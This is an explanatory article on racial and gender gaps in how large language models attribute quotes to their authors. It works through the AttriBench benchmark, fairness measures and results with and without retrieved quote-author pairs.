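# Retrieved examples and group gaps in how language models attribute quotes to authors

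## How retrieved examples could change a gap between groups

Quote attribution is the task of naming the person who wrote or said a quote. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get many quotes wrong, and they name the right author more often for some demographic groups than for others. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, using a collection of quotes called AttriBench. All eleven models they tested named the right author most often for quotes by white men.

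Developers often add material to a model's prompt, the text it reads before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds this material by searching a collection for text related to the question. For quote attribution, the program adds a handful of similar quotes with their authors' names. These examples can eliminate the gap between groups, since the prompt may include the right name, but they can also widen it, depending on whose quotes the search finds.

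### One quote and one author

Zora Neale Hurston wrote in her 1942 autobiography, *Dust Tracks on a Road*, that "there is no agony like bearing an untold story inside you." The quotation site WIST (2017) lists the line under her name, with the chapter and a note that people sometimes credit it to Maya Angelou. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, for example, attributed a slightly different wording to Angelou and explained what she meant by it.

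A model that makes the same mistake gives another writer credit for Hurston's words. Both writers were Black women, so counting the quotes credited to each group would not reveal the error. Accuracy by group is a stricter measure because it counts only quotes attributed to the person who wrote them. The group gap is the difference between two groups' accuracy rates, in percentage points.

A steady difference between groups, repeated over many answers, affects whose ideas readers recognise and pass on, even if each lost credit is a small thing. This is why Berman and colleagues treat attribution as a question of intellectual credit as well as of fact. Omitting a name also makes an author less visible, since a reader who meets Hurston's sentence without her name has no name to look up. Website owners have a similar complaint. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and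 colleagues, 2026) studied about 14,000 logged conversations with search-equipped models and coined the term "attribution gap" for the difference between the relevant pages a model reads and those it cites. Berman and colleagues object to leaving out some groups' names more often than others'. Leaving out a name is not always a fault, and they do not claim that it is when the user has not asked for one.

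### From a quote to a prompt

The search compares meanings rather than matching words. An embedding model turns each quote into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and related texts get embeddings that are close together. Berman and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which by default produces 1,536 numbers for each text, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*. The search needs an embedding for every quote in the collection and one for the quote in the question.

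Next it compares them. Each embedding is an arrow in a space of 1,536 dimensions, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the score equals the dot product. As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the quote in the question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). A quote at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a quote at (1, 0) scores 0.6, and an exact copy scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

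The program then sorts the collection by score and keeps the top k quotes. It adds each one to the prompt with its listed author, as a retrieved pair. The true pair contains the quote being asked about and its correct author. The other pairs, called neighbours, contain different quotes that the search ranks as close in meaning. Berman and colleagues set k to 5 and also put the similarity scores in the prompt. Their collection held every quote they asked about, so the search always retrieved the true pair, with a score of 1.0.

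A working system has no such guarantee, and the score does not depend on who wrote each sentence. Suppose a collection holds the newspaper's wording under Angelou's name and lacks Hurston's original. A search for Hurston's sentence would very likely return the Angelou pair near the top, since the two sentences mean almost the same thing, and the model's input would then include a plausible wrong name.

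### Recalling a name and reading one

Under no-context prompting, the model gets only the quote and the instruction, so it has to recall the author from training. When the prompt includes the true pair, the model only has to read the author's name. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the term RAG, made a similar distinction between "parametric" memory, stored in the numbers a model learns during training, and "non-parametric" memory, a searchable collection that developers can replace when the world changes. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simpler method, close to the one described above, in which an off-the-shelf search system fetched text from Wikipedia and the text was added to the question. This significantly improved the results of smaller models.

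Berman and colleagues found that, across models, recall was more accurate for more famous authors, probably because their names appear more often in the training text. Fame should matter less when a model can read the name in the prompt, since an obscure name is as legible there as a famous one. This is the best reason to hope that retrieval narrows gaps between groups.

Retrieved text can displace a model's recall even when the text doesn't help. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) reported that in larger models retrieved information often overrode what the model could recall, which left those models more exposed to search errors. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was about six points more accurate with no context than with ordinary retrieved passages. The questions it got wrong only with retrieval were ones where the search had missed the relevant text. Asked which team Kaepernick played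 for, it answered correctly from memory, but with the retrieved passages in the prompt it replied that it did not have enough information. The instructions with the passages told it to answer only from them, so part of the six-point drop came from following that instruction. The drop may be smaller with a prompt that lets the model use its memory.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them. The models they tested still made mistakes when it did. When it did not, the models were right 35–62% of the time, which the researchers believe was mostly because they could answer without the text. Retrieval also made the models answer more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and some of the additional answers were wrong.

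### Three rates for each group

The same kind of split, applied to each group of authors separately, gives a formula. For group g,

accuracy = h·u + (1 − h)·m

Here h is the hit rate, the share of questions for which the true pair is among the retrieved pairs. The model names the right author at rate u when the true pair is present and at rate m when it is absent. All three rates can differ between groups. The formula holds exactly for any set of questions, because the true pair is either in the prompt or it is not.

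Of the three, m needs care because it is an average over only the questions that the search missed, which may be harder than the rest. If m is below a group's no-context accuracy, the neighbours may have lowered the model's accuracy, or the missed quotes may be obscure. Asking the same missed questions with no context would distinguish the two explanations.

Now some numbers, all of them invented. Without context, the model names the right author for 25% of group A's quotes and 15% of group B's. With retrieval, u is 0.98 for both groups, so the model reads equally well whoever the author is. When the search misses, m is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, a little below what each group scored without context. Suppose first that the search finds the true pair for 90% of A's quotes but only 60% of B's:

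A: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.902

B: 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.628

Both groups become much more accurate, but the gap grows from 10 points to 27.4. If B's hit rate were 0.9, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.892, and the gap would shrink to one point. Overall accuracy rises steeply in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to show whether the gap grew or shrank.

The comparison also shows that the search, rather than the model, is now the main source of the inequality, since equal hit rates would remove 26.4 of the 27.4 points. Anyone who tested only how the model reads the examples would miss this. B's hit rate doesn't have to fall to 60% for the gap to widen. With A's at 90%, the gap exceeds its original 10 points once B's drops below about 80%.

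When h and u are the same for both groups, the gap shrinks to (1 − h) times the difference in m. When h is 1 for everyone, as in the AttriBench experiment, m drops out and the gap is the difference in u. Such an experiment isolates whether a model uses the names it is given equally for all groups, but it cannot show what happens when the search works better for some authors than for others.

Hit rates could well differ in practice. Berman and colleagues drew their quotes from a corpus in which 82% of authors were White before they balanced it. That figure shows whose words compilers tend to collect, but h depends on the share of each group's quotes that compilers miss, which the figure doesn't measure.

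Fairness could mean equal accuracy across groups after retrieval or equal improvement across groups from retrieval, a distinction drawn in *Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026). Groups that start with different accuracy cannot meet both conditions. In the invented case with equal hit rates, B gains 74.2 points and A gains 65.2, which closes most of the original 10-point gap. Equal improvement would have left the gap at 10 points. For quote attribution, equal accuracy looks like the better target, since how much a model has improved doesn't matter to an author. In Dehghan and McDonald's own tests, on generating Wikipedia articles and titles, retrieval raised average scores but widened the differences in accuracy between groups of topics.

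### Points and ratios

So far, the gap has been the difference between the two groups' accuracy rates. It can also be measured as the ratio of their error rates, and one measure can shrink while the other grows. In another invented case, the search always finds the true pair, and the model reads A's names correctly 99% of the time and B's 97%.

| Invented case | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Gap in points | Error rate of B ÷ error rate of A |
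|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 25% | 15% | 10 | 1.13 |
| Hit rates 0.9 and 0.6 | 90.2% | 62.8% | 27.4 | 3.80 |
| Hit rate 0.9 for both | 90.2% | 89.2% | 1 | 1.10 |
| True pair always present, u of 0.99 and 0.97 | 99% | 97% | 2 | 3.00 |

Between the first row and the last, the gap falls from 10 points to 2, while the ratio of error rates rises from 1.13 to 3. Without context, authors in group B were only slightly more likely than those in group A to lose credit for a quote. With retrieval, authors in both groups rarely lose credit, but those in group B lose it three times as often as those in group A.

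Public health researchers have argued over this for decades. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) shows when the two measures give different results. If both groups' error rates fall, the gap in points narrows when the worse-off group's rate drops by more points. The ratio narrows only when that group's rate drops by a larger proportion, which is harder when it starts higher. In the table, B's error rate falls by more points than A's (82 against 74) but by a smaller proportion (96.5% against 98.7%). The paper gives a real example from infant mortality in the United States, where the difference between Black and White infants fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births between 1950 and 1988, while the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07.

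The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) compared five face recognition systems on White women and White men. One system had a gap of 9.56 points and an error ratio of 1.69, and another had a gap of 3.00 points and a ratio of 3.46. The first was the least fair of the five by points and the second the fairest, but their positions were reversed by ratio.

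The error ratio and the gap in points can both mislead when errors are rare. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, argues that the rarer an outcome becomes, the larger the ratio between groups tends to be, even if the groups' relative position hasn't changed. In his example, 20% of one group and 37% of another fail a test. If the pass mark is lowered until only 5% of the first group fail, about 13% of the second will fail, assuming normally distributed scores. The gap falls from 17 points to 8 and the ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, though nobody's ability has changed. By the same reasoning, a higher error ratio after retrieval may mean only that errors have become rarer. The gap in points can instead hide a disparity, because two groups that both score above 97% cannot be more than three points apart, however unevenly the remaining errors are divided between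 them.

The ratio also depends on whether it compares accuracies or error rates. Dividing accuracies makes the groups in the last row of the table look almost equal, with a ratio of 1.02, down from 1.67 without context. Readers can calculate all of these measures if researchers publish each group's accuracy with and without retrieval, but not if they report only that the gap shrank. In quote attribution, the gap in points and the ratio of error rates are especially likely to lead to different conclusions, because retrieval can move accuracy from the bottom of the scale almost to the top.

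## The AttriBench test without retrieved context

Models have more information about famous authors, and in most quote collections the famous authors are disproportionately White men. Counting right answers by group would therefore mix the effect of fame with whatever else affects the credit each group's authors get. Berman and colleagues built AttriBench to separate the two. It contains equal numbers of quotes from each group, and the groups' authors are equally famous on average.

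### Building two balanced sets

The quotes come from JSTET, a corpus of 500,000 quotes that other researchers compiled for a system that suggests quotes to go with images. The quoted authors are 64% male and 82% White. White men in the corpus had about three times as many Google results, on average, as Black women. A copy of the corpus on Hugging Face, *quotes 500k*, mixes lines from novels and poems with sayings credited to celebrities, and includes Jane Austen, Pablo Neruda, Marilyn Monroe and Lady Gaga.

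Berman and colleagues dropped bands, companies and other authors who are not individuals. They kept quotes of 5 to 30 words, at most ten per author, and discarded any quote that the corpus listed under more than one name. They looked up each author's race and gender in Wikidata, the free database that supports Wikipedia. Where this information was missing, they asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's sonar, multiple-choice questions and kept the author only if both gave the same answers.

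A manual check of 200 authors found that 1% had a wrong label. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%, but random errors would mix the groups and make a gap look smaller. A more important problem is that two models can agree because both are guessing from the name, in which case the labelling would favour authors whose names suggest their race.

Fame is the base-10 logarithm of the number of Google results for the author's name, so 100,000 results give a fame of 5 and a million give 6. The matching program starts from the smallest group (Black women in one set, Latino authors in the other). For each author in that group, it looks for an author with similar fame and number of quotes in each of the other three groups.

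In an example match with invented numbers, the starting author is a Black woman with a fame of 5.00 and six quotes, which puts her in the bin for four to seven quotes. For each other group, the program keeps a running total of how far earlier choices were above or below their starting authors in fame, and it shifts its target to compensate. It then scans upwards from that target to the first unused author in the same bin.

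| Group | Running total before | Target fame | Fame of author found | Quotes | Running total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | +0.10 | 4.90 | 4.93 | 5 | +0.03 |
| White women | 0 | 5.00 | 5.02 | 7 | +0.02 |
| Black men | −0.05 | 5.05 | 5.25 | 4 | +0.20 |

The three authors differ from the starting author by −0.07, +0.02 and +0.25. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0678, which is below the limit of 3, so the program accepts the match. It then takes four quotes from each of the four authors, because the Black man has only four. The next time it looks for a Black man, it will target a fame value 0.20 below the starting author's.

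The outcome depends on the order in which the program processes the starting authors. Berman and colleagues ran it in 100 random orders and kept the run that ranked best on size, average fame and closeness of match. The Intersectional set has 7,964 quotes by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The Multirace set has 7,656 quotes by 3,324 authors, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. It isn't balanced by gender, because that would have made it much smaller.

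### Two prompts and three outcomes

The direct prompt is "Please identify the author of the following quote." The indirect prompt is "Briefly summarize the context in which the following quote was written." The model can answer the indirect prompt with or without naming the author. With both prompts, a standing instruction limits the answer to one sentence.

An answer can name the right author, a wrong author or no author. Omission is the share of answers to the indirect prompt that name no author. Berman and colleagues call this "omission suppression", which is a strong term because a model may leave out the name when it can't identify the author, and a one-sentence limit also makes omission more likely.

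The results are averaged over three answers to each prompt. The models had no web search. Many models can reason in writing before they answer, but this was turned off in every model that had it except GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The results therefore measure quick recall. With time to reason, a model might work out an author from the period and style of a quote, or it might make more confident wrong guesses. Developers have since replaced all eleven models, so the percentages below describe models released by early 2026.

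### Who gets the credit

Under the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of quotes in the Intersectional set and 22.6% in the Multirace set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well, but eight of the eleven models scored below 13% on the Intersectional set. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-4o, on a different collection and found that they were also weak at naming the author or source from the quote alone.

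These are the accuracies for each group in the Intersectional set under the direct prompt, in percent:

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.0 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 24.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29.4 | 21.1 | 19.6 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 18.4 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
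| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.3 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 11.7 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

White men have a statistically significant lead in every row, and in the two strongest models they are 9 and 10 points ahead of the next group. Leads that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each group supplied only 742 independent answers, one per author, GPT-5.1's 9-point lead would be nearly four standard errors.

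Accuracy is highest for White men and differs little among the other three groups. Averaged over the eleven models, it is 17.3% for White men, 11.3% for White women, and 10.9% for both Black men and Black women. In Berman and colleagues' figures, accuracy is lowest for Black women in only four models and tied for lowest in a fifth, although they write that it is consistently lowest for this group. The race and gender gaps do not simply add together, since the drop from White men to White women is nearly as large as the drop from White men to Black women.

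The Multirace set shows larger differences. Average accuracy is 15.4% for White authors, 10.7% for Black authors, 8.3% for Asian authors and 7.2% for Latino authors. In nine models, accuracy for White authors is at least twice that for Latino authors. Berman and colleagues make the same claim about Asian authors, but it holds in only three models. Since this set doesn't account for gender, a group with more men could have an advantage for that reason. That probably doesn't explain the gap between White and Black authors, because before matching, men made up 61% of the White authors and 63% of the Black authors.

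### Who goes unnamed

Models named the right author less often under the indirect prompt, and their ranking changed. On the Intersectional set, GPT-5.1 fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, while Kimi-K2.5 fell only from 22.5% to 16.4% and now ranked above GPT-5.1. How often a model credits authors in ordinary use therefore depends on both how it tends to answer and what it can recall.

Omission was common, and its rate varied by group. Averaged over the eleven models, answers named nobody for 46.8% of quotes by White men, 57.1% by White women, 57.9% by Black men and 61.3% by Black women. In the Multirace set, the averages were 48.1% for White authors, 55.7% for Black authors, 57.7% for Latino authors and 61.4% for Asian authors. Every model named nobody more often for quotes by Black women than for quotes by Black men, although accuracy was about the same for the two groups.

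One of the examples in the paper is a quote by the novelist Alice Walker. GPT-5.1 named her when asked for the author but left her out when asked for the context, although it named another author of similar fame in both cases. If most omissions were like this one, the gap would show models withholding names that they know. Subtracting accuracy and omission from 100% gives the share of wrong names, and it suggests a more mixed picture:

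| Model and group, indirect prompt | Right author | Wrong author | No author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, White men | 18.3% | 34.6% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.1, Black women | 11.4% | 24.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, White men | 23.6% | 22.0% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Black women | 13.5% | 17.6% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5, White men | 22.6% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Black women | 14.3% | 45.4% | 40.3% |

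GPT-5.1 left out the author 16.8 points more often for quotes by Black women than for quotes by White men. Additional correct names for White men account for only 6.9 of those points, and additional wrong names account for the other 9.9. The gap in omission rates therefore overstates how much more often GPT-5.1 credited White men correctly. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct names account for 10.1 points of a 14.5-point gap.

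Some results still suggest that models leave out names they could have given, and do so unevenly across groups. GPT-5.1's accuracy under the indirect prompt was 54% of its accuracy under the direct prompt for White men, but 46% for Black women. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 66% and 60%. In both models, the gap between the groups shrank in percentage points, but the ratio between their accuracies grew. These figures compare averages, so a sharper test would take the quotes a model attributed correctly under the direct prompt and count how many it left unattributed under the indirect one. Another way to rule out ignorance is to put the right name in the prompt, and models then omit the author much less often.

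### How well the test controls for fame

The average fame of the four groups in the Intersectional set differs by at most 0.0017, or less than half a percent in the number of Google results. If those results measure fame correctly, a difference in average fame cannot explain a 10-point gap. Individual authors are matched less closely. The limit of 3 would accept three authors who each had nearly ten times as many results as the starting author, and the typical difference in the final set is about 0.3, or a factor of two. These differences cancel out in the averages but could still matter if accuracy rises much faster at one end of the fame scale than at the other. However, the groups' distributions of fame are also broadly similar.

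The larger doubt is whether Google results measure an author's fame. A search for a poet called James Brown would also return the singer's results, so the program would match the poet with far more famous people. If White men share their names with others more often than Black women do, their scores overstate their fame, and the true gap is wider than the measured one. The true gap is narrower if Black women share names more often.

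Berman and colleagues found that the link between fame and accuracy was strongest in the best models, which suggests that the Google count captures something relevant to recall. But a trend across all authors doesn't rule out a constant error in the count for one group. Counting the same names in another large collection of text wouldn't rule it out either, since a name shared with other people raises both counts. A more direct test would count only pages that mention the name together with a book title or another detail that identifies the author.

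A model has to connect a name with a particular sentence, so even a perfect count of how often each name appears would be incomplete. A senator or an athlete can be very famous even if few websites quote her. If White men's quotes appear with their names more often than other people's do, models would learn more of those pairings without treating any group's names differently. Other authors would lose the same credit, but the cause would be missing text, which retrieval can supply. Comparing groups on quotes that appear equally often with their authors' names would show how much of the gap remains.

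Genre could have a similar effect. The matching accounts for how many quotes an author has, but not for their sources. A line from a much-studied novel appears in many editions, essays and study guides, while a remark from an interview may appear on one page. The sample rows in *quotes 500k* contain plenty of both. If one group's quotes come more often from classic novels and another's from interviews, equally famous authors would have unequal chances of being correctly identified.

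Some of the names in the corpus are also doubtful. In *quotes 500k*, the line "If you can make a woman laugh, you can make her do anything" appears under Marilyn Monroe with the tag "attributed-no-source", and a saying about love and courage appears under Lao Tzu with the tag "widely-misattributed". Both are short enough to pass the length filter, and discarding quotes with two listed authors doesn't remove a misattributed quote if the corpus lists only the wrong author. The test then counts the misattribution as correct and the real author as wrong. The effect on the gap depends on who is wrongly credited. If it is mostly White men, part of their lead in accuracy may come from models repeating the same misattributions as the corpus.

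## The AttriBench test with five retrieved quote and author pairs

Berman and colleagues reran AttriBench with five retrieved quote and author pairs in every prompt, including the right author's name. Any remaining gap between groups therefore had to come from how the models used the name, rather than from not knowing it. When the prompt asked for the author, all eleven models gave the right name almost every time, whatever the author's group. When it asked only for the context of the quote, several still credited White men more often than anyone else. In two models that recall few authors, the gap was wider with the retrieved names than without them.

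### The five pairs

The program retrieves five quote and author pairs from the test set itself by cosine similarity between text-embedding-3-small embeddings, so the true pair is always among them, with a score of 1.0. It adds the pairs and their similarity scores to the end of the prompt, after the words "Retrieved examples". The rest of the prompt is the same as in the test without retrieval.

If Hurston's line about the untold story were in the set, it would appear twice in the prompt, once after the instruction and once among the examples, beside her name and the number 1.0. The other four examples would be similar quotes, perhaps about silence or writing. With a hit rate of 1 for every group, accuracy equals u, the rate at which a model names the right author when the true pair is present.

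A stronger embedding model would not have raised the hit rate. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced text-embedding-3-small and a larger, more powerful model, which turns each text into twice as many numbers, according to OpenAI's developer guide. Both models give an exact copy of a quote the top score, so the larger one could have changed only the other four retrieved pairs.

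The neighbours were also more balanced across groups than those in an ordinary collection, because each group supplies a quarter of the quotes in the test set, whereas most authors in the original corpus were White. A model that mistakenly copies a neighbour's author is therefore less likely to name a White author than it would be with the full corpus. Some neighbours may even have the correct author, since the Intersectional set has about 2.7 quotes per author and writers return to their themes.

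The similarity scores make the task even easier. A program could get every answer right by ignoring the words and copying the name beside the score of 1.0. High accuracy should therefore be expected from any model that can read its prompt, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

### Asking for the author

Under the direct prompt, accuracy was near-perfect in every model. GPT-5.1 had recalled far more authors than GPT-OSS-120B, but their accuracy differed little with the true pair in the prompt. An author's fame cannot have mattered much either, because a model that gets almost every quote right can't be much less accurate for little-known authors than for famous ones.

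The scores still count the corpus's doubtful names as correct. Near-perfect accuracy therefore means that the models almost always gave the listed name, which is good only where that name is correct.

Berman and colleagues also tried an "indirect overt" prompt, which asks for a brief summary of the context, like the indirect prompt, but adds "mentioning the author if relevant". Without the retrieved pairs, GPT-5.1 named the right author under this prompt for 23.3% of quotes by White men, 15.4% by White women, 14.9% by Black men and 15.0% by Black women. With the pairs, the figures were 98.0%, 98.4%, 98.4% and 99.1%, in the same order.

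With the retrieved pairs, accuracy on quotes by White men went from 8.3 points above accuracy on quotes by Black women to 1.1 points below it. Accuracy rose by 84.1 points for Black women and 74.7 for White men, so the pairs helped most where recall had been weakest. The results were similar in the other models. In all eleven models, accuracy for every group in the Intersectional set ended up between 97.7% and 99.7%, and in nine of them it was at least as high for Black women as for White men.

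These last differences are too small to interpret. Berman and colleagues scored the answers by using patterns to find anything resembling an author's name and comparing it with the correct name and its known variants. When GPT-4o-mini checked 1,000 of these classifications, it agreed with 99%. A 1% error rate in the scoring is about as large as the models' remaining error rates of 1% or 2%. GPT-5.1's error rate is now more than twice as high for White men as for Black women (2.0% against 0.9%), but a few unusual spellings could produce that ratio.

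The scoring could also work less well for some groups than for others. In the Multirace set, with pairs and the reminder, accuracy was lowest for Asian authors in at least seven models, at 96.8% to 99.1%. A pattern can easily miss names that have several romanised spellings, or that put the family name first in some sources and last in others. The GPT-4o-mini check gave one figure for all answers, so it can't show whether this happened. The differences are rarely more than one or two percentage points.

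For a prompt that mentions the author, then, u is practically the same for all groups. Whether a working system would treat them equally depends on the two rates that the experiment doesn't measure. Berman and colleagues did not run the test without the true pair, so there is no value for m, and neighbours alone might raise or lower a model's accuracy. For a rough calculation, suppose that GPT-5.1 with the reminder does as well after a failed search as it does without pairs. If the search finds the true pair for 90% of quotes in both groups, accuracy is

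White men: 0.9 × 0.980 + 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.905

Black women: 0.9 × 0.991 + 0.1 × 0.150 = 0.907

If the search finds the true pair for only 80% of quotes by Black women, the model's accuracy on those quotes is 0.8 × 0.991 + 0.2 × 0.150 = 0.823. The gap is then 8.2 points, almost exactly what it was before retrieval. A ten-point difference in hit rates would therefore undo the reduction in the gap, even if the model uses the retrieved pairs equally well for every group.

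### Asking only for the context

For the indirect prompt, which doesn't mention the author, Berman and colleagues report the share of answers that fail to name the correct author although the true pair is present. They call it evidence-conditioned suppression, or suppression with evidence for short. It is 100% minus u, and these are the values in percent:

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
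|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.3 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 26.4 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 15.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8.3 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
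| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4 Maverick each failed to credit about one in seven quotes by White men and about one in four by Black women, with White women and Black men in between. At the other extreme, GLM-5 almost always named the author, and its rates for the groups differ by less than a percentage point.

All the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to the choice of words. GPT-OSS-120B may therefore have named a writer in one answer and left her out of the next, so its rate of 26% doesn't mean that it always left out the same quarter of the authors.

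The Multirace set has larger gaps, and in more models:

| Model | White | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 21.9 | 32.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 17.6 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.0 | 16.9 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.1 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.1 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.8 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
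| Kimi-K2.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| GLM-5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

GPT-OSS-120B failed to credit Latino authors twice as often as White authors. DeepSeek-V3.1's rates for the four groups in the Intersectional set had been nearly equal, at 17% or 18%, but here its rate of leaving authors uncredited was nearly nine percentage points higher for Latino and Asian authors than for White authors. Testing DeepSeek-V3.1 only on Black and White authors would have missed this gap, so a model that looks fair in one comparison can still look unfair in another.

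GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 credit nearly everyone, so their gaps between groups can't be large in points. DeepSeek-V3.1's results on the Intersectional set show that leaving names out doesn't necessarily create a gap.

Berman and colleagues found that White men had a significantly lower rate than every other group in only three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), and White authors did in six. This criterion is strict, because a model doesn't meet it if even one other group has a similar rate. GPT-5.1 doesn't meet it in the Multirace set because its rate for Black authors (4.8%) is close to its rate for White authors (4.2%), although its rate for Asian authors (12.1%) is almost three times the rate for White authors.

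GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 1,200 quotes from each set with pairs, or 300 per group, because running them on everything would have cost too much. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference between White men and Black men is therefore about five quotes against one, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.1's 7.9-point difference between White and Asian authors is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than three standard errors from zero even if each quote counts as a single answer.

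The paper gives average gaps of 4 points between White men and Black women, and 6 points between White authors and Latino or Asian authors. These averages match the results for the nine models that answered every quote. Including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowers them to 3.2 and 5.3 points. Neither set of averages describes a typical model, since GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4 Maverick account for more than 60% of the total gap between White men and Black women.

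### The gap before and after

Berman and colleagues compare suppression rates with the pairs to omission rates without them, and conclude that the pairs reduce the disparities without eliminating them. But the two rates count different failures. The suppression rates include wrong names as well as missing ones, even though the paper introduces suppression as leaving out the author entirely. Testing whether the pairs narrowed these gaps requires the same measure with and without them.

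The difference is large in a model that often guesses. Without pairs, Kimi-K2.5 named nobody for 25.8% of quotes by White men and gave a wrong name for another 51.6%. The sum, 77.4%, is the figure to compare with its 4.7% suppression with evidence. Subtracting 4.7 from 25.8 would greatly understate how much the pairs helped.

Comparing the gap in omission without pairs to the gap in suppression with evidence can also give the wrong direction of change. In Llama-4 Maverick, the gap between White men and Black women was 13.0 points in omission and 10.5 in suppression with evidence, so the pairs seem to have narrowed it. But the gap in how often the model named the right author grew. Without pairs, the model did so under the indirect prompt for only 9.8% of quotes by White men, so their lead over Black women was at most 9.8 points, compared with 10.5 with pairs.

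Right names under the same prompt are the fair basis for comparison. For the three models with the best recall, the results are:

| Model, indirect prompt | White men, without and with pairs | Black women, without and with pairs | Gap without pairs | Gap with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% → 98.3% | 13.5% → 99.2% | 10.1 | −0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22.6% → 95.3% | 14.3% → 93.8% | 8.3 | 1.5 |
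| GPT-5.1 | 18.3% → 96.4% | 11.4% → 96.1% | 6.9 | 0.3 |

The gap almost disappeared in all three models. Because the samples for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were small, their gaps with pairs are uncertain by two or three points, but the gaps shrank by much more than that. For Kimi-K2.5, the ratio of error rates rose even though the gap shrank. It failed on quotes by Black women 1.11 times as often as on quotes by White men without pairs, and 1.32 times as often with them.

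GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B very probably belong with these three. Without pairs, white men had a significant lead in correct attributions in every model under the indirect prompt. Under both the direct prompt and the author reminder, that lead was seven or eight points in GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and four or five in Qwen3.5-397B. With pairs, the gaps under the indirect prompt are −0.4, 1.0 and 0.3 points, respectively. The result is unclear for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-Next-80B and Mixtral-8x7B. Their gaps with pairs are between 3.5 and 4.2 points, about the same as their gaps without pairs under the other two prompts.

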